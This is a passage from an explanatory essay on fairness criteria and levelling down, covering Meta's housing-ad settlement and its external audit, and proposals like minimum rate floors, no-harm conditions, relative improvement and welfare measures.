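In March 2004, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone because it would not take part in excluding same-sex couples. Its commissioners had planned to issue licences to those couples, but the state's attorney general warned against it. Rather than go back to serving only opposite-sex couples, the commissioners refused everyone until the courts had settled the question. Like Jackson, the county made a service equally unavailable to all, but its motive was the opposite, its refusal was temporary, and couples could get a licence in a neighbouring county.

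Statistical parity can't distinguish Jackson from Benton County. Brake's approach can, but people may disagree about what a decision expresses. Blackmun wrote that he could not see the closure of Jackson's pools as an official statement that black people were inferior, although the city's history makes the dissenters' reading much more convincing.

The approach also works best when something has been withdrawn. If a firm has always paid everyone too little, it hasn't shut out any group or rejected a demand for equality, so there may be no insulting message to detect, even though the wages are too low.

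### Extending a burden

These cases all concern benefits, but a government can also equalize a burden by imposing it on more people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the British Parliament allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign nationals without trial if he suspected them of involvement in international terrorism and could not deport them. As Quimbee's *A. and Others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* explains, some of the threat came from British nationals, but the law allowed him to detain only foreigners.

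In December 2004, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared the power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, reasoned that if the government could deal with British suspects without locking them up, it had not shown why it couldn't do the same with foreign ones. According to LCCSA's *A (FC) & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a case summary for criminal lawyers, the court made the declaration because the power was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality or immigration status.

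Parliament could have ended the discrimination by allowing British suspects to be detained as well, but that would not have made detention any more proportionate. The second ground, proportionality, therefore limited how badly the government could treat everyone.

In 2005, Parliament replaced the power with "control orders", which could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a person met. The orders could apply to people of any nationality. Foreign suspects were better off than they had been in prison, but British suspects became subject to new restrictions.

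Lord Bingham quoted the American judge Robert Jackson, who argued in 1949 that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone whatever they want to impose on a minority. Voters will then resist harsh laws that could affect them too. This is a good argument for equality even when it extends a burden, but it depends on most voters expecting to bear that burden. On paper, anyone could be placed under a control order, but only a few dozen people were, so most British voters had little reason to fear the orders.

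### A settlement that counts only shares

In 2022, the US Justice Department settled a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over discrimination in how it showed housing advertisements. Even if an advertiser wants to reach everybody, Meta's software predicts who is likely to click and can show the advertisement mostly to one race or sex. Meta agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to correct this for housing advertisements, under court oversight that was to run until June 27, 2026. It later chose to use the system for job and credit advertisements too.

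The settlement measures unfairness by comparing two shares for each group. The *eligible ratio*, e, is the group's share of all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio*, d, is the group's share of the views of the advertisement in question. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |e − d|, added up over the groups

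Variance here means the smallest share of views that would have to move from one group to another for each group's share of views to match its eligible ratio. This differs from variance in statistics. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and an advertisement gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

The formula uses only shares, so the number of views makes no difference to the result.

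| Views by men | Views by women | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 10% |

An advertisement with 500 views from men and 500 from women scores the same as one with 5,000 from each. It scores better than one with 6,000 views from men and 4,000 from women, even though that advertisement gets twelve times as many views from men and eight times as many from women. The delivery ratios would be undefined for an advertisement nobody saw, but the settlement's targets cover only advertisements with at least 300 views.

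Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race to 10% or less for 81% of them. An outside firm checked the figures every four months, using data that Meta supplied. The firm received no information about costs and ran no test advertisements, so it could not compare the results with what would have happened without the system.

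*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Basileal Imana and three other computer scientists, identifies two more weaknesses in these terms. Because the settlement counts views instead of people, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its audience. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. (The researchers show that the terms allow this, not that Meta does it.)

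### How the system closes the gap

Each time a person could see an advertisement, Meta runs an automatic auction to choose which one to show. An advertisement's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a rating for quality. Meta sets the bids for advertisers, within their budgets.

According to Meta's description, which Imana and colleagues summarize, the Variance Reduction System regularly measures the variance while an advertisement is running and adjusts the bids up or down. The part that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance to predict which adjustment will bring the shares closer to their targets. Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

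Such a system can close a gap by bidding more for the group that sees too little of an advertisement or by bidding less for the group that sees more. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $20, and a view costs 1 cent for men and 2 cents for women. Without correction, the budget buys 1,200 views by men and 400 by women. The system could move money from men to women and buy about 667 views by each. It could also bid less for men until they had only 400 views too, leaving $8 unspent. If the target is equal shares, the variance is zero in both cases.

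The settlement doesn't rule out the second result. Imana and colleagues cite simulations by Joachim Baumann and others in which fairness measures in advertising risked levelling down unless the platform considered only solutions that kept total views from falling. The simulations used simplified models, so they show that levelling down can happen, but not how often it does in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases from other kinds of decisions in which requirements meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

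### Testing it with real advertisements

To find out what the system does in practice, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical advertisements and switched the system on for one of each pair by labelling it as a housing advertisement. None was really for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules. The six advertisements they used were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of black and white people and of men and women. They tested each advertisement on three audiences, separately for race and sex, which made 36 pairs.

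Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. The system reduced it to below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 advertisements.

But switching the system on also reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by an average of 9.8%, so fewer people learned about what was on offer. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12%.

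The researchers looked at the hair product more closely because they expected Meta to show it mostly to black women. In four of the six pairs, both groups saw less of it when the system was on. This is worse than lowering the better-off group to the other's level, because the group that was supposed to gain also lost. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot without a matching gain for the other.

The results for variance are less certain than those for reach and cost. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This meant those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to the target. The figures for reach and cost don't depend on this estimate, but they come from small campaigns. The two advertisements in each pair also went to different people, so they may have faced different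 competition.

The researchers also tried the job and credit labels, for which Meta uses the system voluntarily and had no legal targets to meet. Without the system, 60–65% of the hair product's audience was black. With the housing label this fell to about 43–44%, close to the estimated target of 42%, but with the job and credit labels it was still 55–60%.

A simpler method did better than Meta's. The researchers divided the $20 into four separate $5 campaigns, for black men, black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. This shows that reaching a more balanced audience did not require the losses under Meta's system. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they are trying to reach,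 but Meta already estimates it and could use those estimates to divide the budgets for them.

But the researchers point out that equal budgets don't guarantee equal views. In the example with different prices, spending $10 on each sex would buy 1,000 views by men and 500 by women. The variance would be about 17%, above the 10% limit, whereas showing the advertisement 400 times to each sex would give a variance of zero. The settlement's measure would therefore rate the first option as less fair, even though both men and women would see the advertisement more often.

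## What must be added to parity to rule out uniform mistreatment?

A regulator could fix this flaw in the Meta settlement by keeping its measure and adding a minimum number of views for each group. Researchers have proposed several such requirements, some to accompany parity and some to replace it. Three constant rules at the college are useful for testing them: refusing all 1,000 applicants, admitting them all, and giving everyone a 40% chance in a lottery. All three satisfy parity, so only the added requirement can exclude them.

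Any requirement added to parity should distinguish good constant rules from bad ones, because both satisfy parity. Giving every adult a vote and giving nobody a vote are both constant rules, but only the first is right. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, taking the vote away from men could not have extended it to women.

### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose to replace the demand for equal rates with *minimum rate constraints*. If M(a) is some rate for group a, such as its selection rate or recall, the constraint is

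M(a) ≥ t, for every group a

where t is the floor. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that this is a family of criteria, since the proposal doesn't say which rate has to reach the floor. The choice determines which constant rules pass. With a floor of 35%, the results are as follows.

| Rate that must reach 35% | Refuse everyone | Admit everyone | 40% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
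| Selection rate | Fails (0%) | Passes (100%) | Passes (40%) |
| Share of qualified people admitted (recall) | Fails (0%) | Passes (100%) | Passes (40%) |
| Share of unqualified people refused | Passes (100%) | Fails (0%) | Passes (60%) |
| Qualified share of those admitted | Undefined | Fails (30% in group B) | Fails (30% in group B) |

Any floor above zero on selection rates or recall excludes refusing everyone, but no such floor can exclude admitting everyone. A floor above zero on the share of unqualified people refused excludes admitting everyone, but it can't exclude refusing everyone. Under a constant rule, recall and the share of unqualified people refused add up to 100%, so floors on both that total more than 100%, such as 60% each, exclude every constant rule. The college can meet these floors only if its files are informative enough. The pair would make no sense for voting, where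 the right floor is 100% of adults, which only a constant rule can meet.

To apply a floor, Mittelstadt and colleagues start with a trained model and shift the cut-off separately for each group. Each combination of shifts gives a different classifier. They now measure fairness by the lowest rate in any group. They discard any classifier that is both less accurate and less fair than another, and choose among the rest.

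They tried this on the training part of the Adult census data, where ordinary parity had steadily lowered men's selection rate. As they raised the floor, women's rate rose until it reached parity with men's, which did not fall. After that, both rates rose together.

Accuracy fell a long way as the floor approached 100%, because most people in the data have a negative label. Closing a gap with a floor also usually reduces accuracy more than closing it with parity, because the developer can't preserve accuracy by lowering the better-off group's rate. The college example shows the same pattern if the college knows who is qualified and loses twice as much from admitting an unqualified applicant as it gains from admitting a qualified one.

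| Requirement | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Value to the college |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | 420 |
| Parity | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) | 300 |
| Floor of 40% | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 340 |
| Floor of 50% | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 260 |

The 50% floor gives equal rates, as parity does, but nobody loses a place and the college is 40 worse off. The 40% floor leaves a ten-percentage-point gap but leaves the college better off than parity does. Mittelstadt and colleagues found something similar on the Adult data. Raising women's rate only as far as ordinary parity would have, and leaving men's alone, kept more accuracy than either ordinary parity or raising women's rate to match men's. They add that one can't decide which of the two floors is better on the basis of mathematical convenience.

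A developer can also combine parity with a ban on lowering rates. The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) has an option for this, and its documentation gives an example with parity to within one percentage point. Another example, which uses images of skin conditions, requires a recall of at least 70% in every group.

A floor on a group's rate still protects only the group's average. If the college has to admit at least 40% of each group, it can meet that requirement by admitting unqualified people. Even if it has to admit at least 70% of the qualified people in each group, it can reject the other 30% for no reason.

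### When acceptance does harm

Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, restate the floor as an upper limit on harm. They ask why, if refusal is the harm, we shouldn't just select everyone and stop using machine learning. Part of their answer is that acceptance can be harmful too. Someone who can't repay a loan may go bankrupt, and an unnecessary medical test is alarming at best and can occasionally kill.

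If the college were a lender and "qualified" meant able to repay, lending to all 1,000 applicants would leave 580 of them with debts they couldn't pay. That could be uniform mistreatment, yet it would meet any minimum selection rate. One version of the lending model in Valdrighi and colleagues leaves out this harm. It counts only refusal as a loss to applicants and measures fairness by the loss of the worse-off group. A lender that cared only about this kind of fairness would accept everyone, even though the model elsewhere allows for loans that become burdensome.

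Measuring harm by mistaken acceptances leads to the opposite constant rule. Goethals and colleagues give the example of the share of police stops in which the person stopped had done nothing wrong. If harm grows with the number of people selected, selecting nobody minimizes it. That may be fine for police stops, but a lender that did the same would make no loans. Goethals and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum overall selection rate in such cases.

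### Fixing the total

Setting the overall selection rate at r means, for the college, that

0.6 × (selection rate of A) + 0.4 × (selection rate of B) = r

If parity also holds, both groups' rates must equal r. With 420 places to fill, r is 42%. Refusing everyone and admitting everyone both fail, and so does the 40% lottery, which would leave about 20 places empty. The only constant rule that passes is a 42% lottery.

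Goethals and colleagues treat favourable decisions as a limited resource. Once every place is in use, one group can gain only if another loses, so they don't count that loss as levelling down, though they do count deliberately leaving places empty. They also prove that if the aim is to minimise the worst-off group's harm, and harm always falls when a group gets more places, the groups end up with equal harm. If a place were empty, the college could give it to the worst-off group, and if one group were better off, it could spare some of its places. With refusal as the harm, the college ends up with a rate of 42% in each group. Parity then follows from helping the worst-off group with a limited supply, an aim that levelling down can't achieve.

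The decision maker could instead add places. If the college admits 50% of group A and 30% of group B, it can reach parity by adding 80 places for group B, without taking any from group A. Goethals and colleagues note that the number of extra places needed for parity is always bounded. Equal recall may require selecting everyone in the disadvantaged group, and equalizing the qualified share of those selected may be impossible.

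In advertising, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* recommends that future regulation address levelling down explicitly. A ban on reducing total views would do this, but it could also prevent worthwhile changes. In the earlier example, showing the ad equally often to men and women on the same $20 budget cut total views from 1,600 to about 1,333. The ban would rule out that split as well as the wasteful one with 400 views for each sex. To equalize views without reducing the total, the advertiser would have to buy 800 for each sex, which would cost $24.

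### No group worse off than before

The *no-harm condition* compares a new rule with the old one:

harm to group a under the new rule ≤ harm to group a under the old rule, for every group a

In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the harm is prediction error and the old rule is the ordinarily trained model. If the old rule is good, the condition protects strongly against uniform mistreatment. For example, if a college already admits exactly the qualified applicants, no constant rule meets the condition, because each one makes mistakes in both groups and the old rule made none.

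But suppose the old rule was to refuse everyone. Refusing everyone again does no additional harm, so it passes. If harm means error, no other constant rule passes. Admitting everyone would raise the error rate in group B from 30% to 70%, and the 40% lottery would raise it to 46%. A condition meant to protect applicants would stop the college from switching to a lottery. If harm means being refused, every rule passes.

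A rule that refuses everyone can arise without ill will, since ordinary training for accuracy can produce one when the files contain no information about who is qualified.

The condition can also be expensive. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) gives an example from environmental policy, where the goal was to narrow the gap between communities with more and less poverty. The less poor communities had to keep at least the benefit they would have had under the policy with the greatest total benefit. This guarantee required increasing the budget by at least half, and the remaining gap was larger than without it.

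### Maximin and relative improvement

*Maximin* needs neither a floor nor an old rule. It selects the rule that makes the lowest M(a) as high as possible. If M is the selection rate, that rule is always to admit everyone. If M is accuracy, refusing everyone and the 40% lottery both score 50% for the worst-off group, and admitting everyone scores 30%. A college that can use applicants' files may do better. If 60% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants have strong files, admitting only applicants with strong files gives the correct decision for 65% of group A and 67% of group B, so maximin excludes all three constant rules.

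Comparing raw accuracy is awkward if one group is harder to predict than another. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, instead compare how much of the possible improvement each group gets. For each group, they calculate

(baseline error − error of the rule) / (baseline error − lowest error any available rule achieves for that group)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average income for everybody. A group scores 0% if the rule does only as well as the baseline, 100% if it does as well as possible for that group, and below 0% if it does worse than the baseline. Han and colleagues choose the rule that makes the lowest group score as high as possible.

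They show why this matters by predicting incomes in North Dakota from age alone. Age reduces the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. An existing method, minimax regret, minimizes the largest shortfall of any group from its best possible result. Here it gives non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and white workers −74%. If the possible gain is 10 units for non-white workers and 1 for white workers, the shortfalls are nearly equal, at about 1.8 and 1.74. But white workers would get better predictions if the model predicted the same income for everyone. Relative improvement gives both groups 57% of their possible gain.

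Han and colleagues prove that their method never leaves a group worse off than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the rules the developer can choose. The proof relies on this condition. The baseline scores 0% for every group, so if it is available, the lowest group score under the best available rule can't be below 0%.

They describe the problem as a negotiation between groups, in which the baseline is what everyone gets if there is no agreement. Their solution matches one that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for bargaining problems in 1975. The outcome depends on the baseline, which here is usually a constant rule.

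At the college, a natural baseline is to refuse everyone, since most applicants are unqualified. This rule scores 0% in both groups. Every other constant rule scores 0% or lower in at least one group, because at least half the people in some group must be unqualified, and no constant rule makes fewer mistakes in that group than refusing everyone. So any rule that scores above 0% in every group must vary from person to person. Requiring a score above 0% in every group, in addition to parity, would exclude all three constants.

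Relative improvement would not help the underpaid candidates in Fish and Stark's hiring market. They all produce the same surplus, so if the firm predicts surplus, the baseline is already perfect and the formula divides by zero. Han and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every group has something to gain. Relative improvement also measures how well a rule predicts, not how well it treats people, so a firm that predicted exactly how little each candidate would accept, and offered that, would score 100%.

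### Measuring what decisions are worth

Welfare measures count how good the decisions are for the people who receive them. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, take the name from a thought experiment of Rawls's, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Heidari and colleagues ask which decision rule a cautious person would choose without knowing which applicant they will be. If person i gets a benefit bᵢ, the requirement is

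average of bᵢ^α ≥ τ

where τ is the floor and α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α gives more weight to people who get little. Unlike parity, this measure ranks a benefit of 1 for everyone above a benefit of 0.8 for everyone. It can also prefer an unequal outcome. In one of their examples, five people get between 0.78 and 1.3, and the measure ranks this above 0.8 for all five, because four people gain substantially and one loses very little.

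Someone has to choose the benefit values. In their experiment with yes/no decisions, Heidari and colleagues used 0 for a qualified person who is refused, 1 for anyone who gets the correct decision, and 1.5 for an unqualified person who is accepted. The table applies these values to the college with α at 0.8. The last column replaces the 1.5 with 0.1, on the assumption that admission is bad for unqualified people.

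| Rule | Unqualified people gain from admission (1.5) | Unqualified people are harmed by admission (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 40% lottery | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Admit everyone | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Admit exactly the qualified | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the original benefits, a floor of 0.9 excludes refusing everyone and the lottery, but admitting everyone still scores higher than a perfect rule. With the changed benefits, the same floor excludes all three constant rules, and admitting everyone ranks worst. Heidari and colleagues assume that people always benefit from getting more than they deserve, which is reasonable for a salary but not for a loan someone can't repay.

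They also tested the measure on criminal-justice records. Inequality between individuals fell as they raised the welfare floor, but at very high floors the classifier gave almost everyone the favourable decision. Requiring a very high level of welfare can therefore lead to a constant rule, as parity can, but one at the opposite end of the diagonal.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, imagine a planner who has a limited budget of favourable decisions and gives each person's welfare a weight. They prove that the decisions of any classifier trained to minimize its errors are the planner's best choice under some set of weights. With a budget of zero, the planner's best choice is to refuse everyone. Requiring the greatest weighted welfare therefore rules out very little until someone justifies the weights and the budget.

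Hu and Chen's other main result suggests a more modest addition to parity. Someone who always prefers the classifier with the smaller gap will sometimes choose one that gives both groups fewer favourable decisions and is also worse for the decision maker. Hu and Chen found examples of this in the Adult data. A sensible safeguard would be to reject a classifier with a smaller gap if another is better for both groups and the decision maker. But if the college loses money on each extra admission, this safeguard doesn't rule out refusing everyone, because any alternative is worse for the college.

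### Who sets the floor?

Each of these additions needs a standard that parity doesn't provide: a minimum rate, a total, an old rule or a scale of benefits. Medicine often already has such a standard. Goethals and colleagues note that data scientists and others involved in a cancer-screening project may have to agree on an acceptable overall recall. The same people could also agree on a minimum for each group. Mittelstadt and colleagues want the people involved in each application to discuss what level of harm is acceptable.

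A floor may be useless if the decision maker sets it alone. A college could promise to admit at least 1% of each group and then admit 1% of applicants by lottery. An outside standard is harder to manipulate. It could be based on what people are due, as when a college has promised a place to everyone who is qualified, or on what they need. A minimum wage is a floor set by someone other than the employer. In Fish and Stark's market, a minimum wage of 1 would rule out paying everyone nothing. The firm could still pay everyone exactly 1 and keep the whole surplus, so the level of the floor matters as much as having one.

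The floor also has to be achievable. With 420 places, the college can't guarantee both groups a selection rate above 42%. But setting the floor at what is achievable now would take the current number of places as given, even if the college could easily create more.

Another possibility is to ask the public, but people's judgements of fairness may depend heavily on what they think is normal. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In a typical question, a model trained only on one group was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the other was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three shared models: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that matched the separate models' 88% and 78%.

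When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the shared model that kept the difference. They rated it significantly fairer than equal accuracy at the average of the two levels. There was weaker evidence that they also rated it above equal accuracy at the higher level, which would have helped one group and harmed nobody. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate. They also preferred equal accuracy at the higher level when they had no information about the separate models.

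This suggests that how much people value equality depends on how it comes about. The result offers little support for a high floor, because the ratings hardly changed with whether the separate models were both 90% or both 70% accurate. Tong and colleagues think participants used the separate models as a reference point, just as the no-harm condition uses the old rule. This would explain the odd preference against raising the worse-off group.

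The participants were mostly young, well educated and familiar with machine learning, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey met the researchers' standards for completeness and consistency. They never rated a model that was worse for both groups than the separate models, so the study doesn't show whether people would call such a model fair if it treated both groups equally badly.
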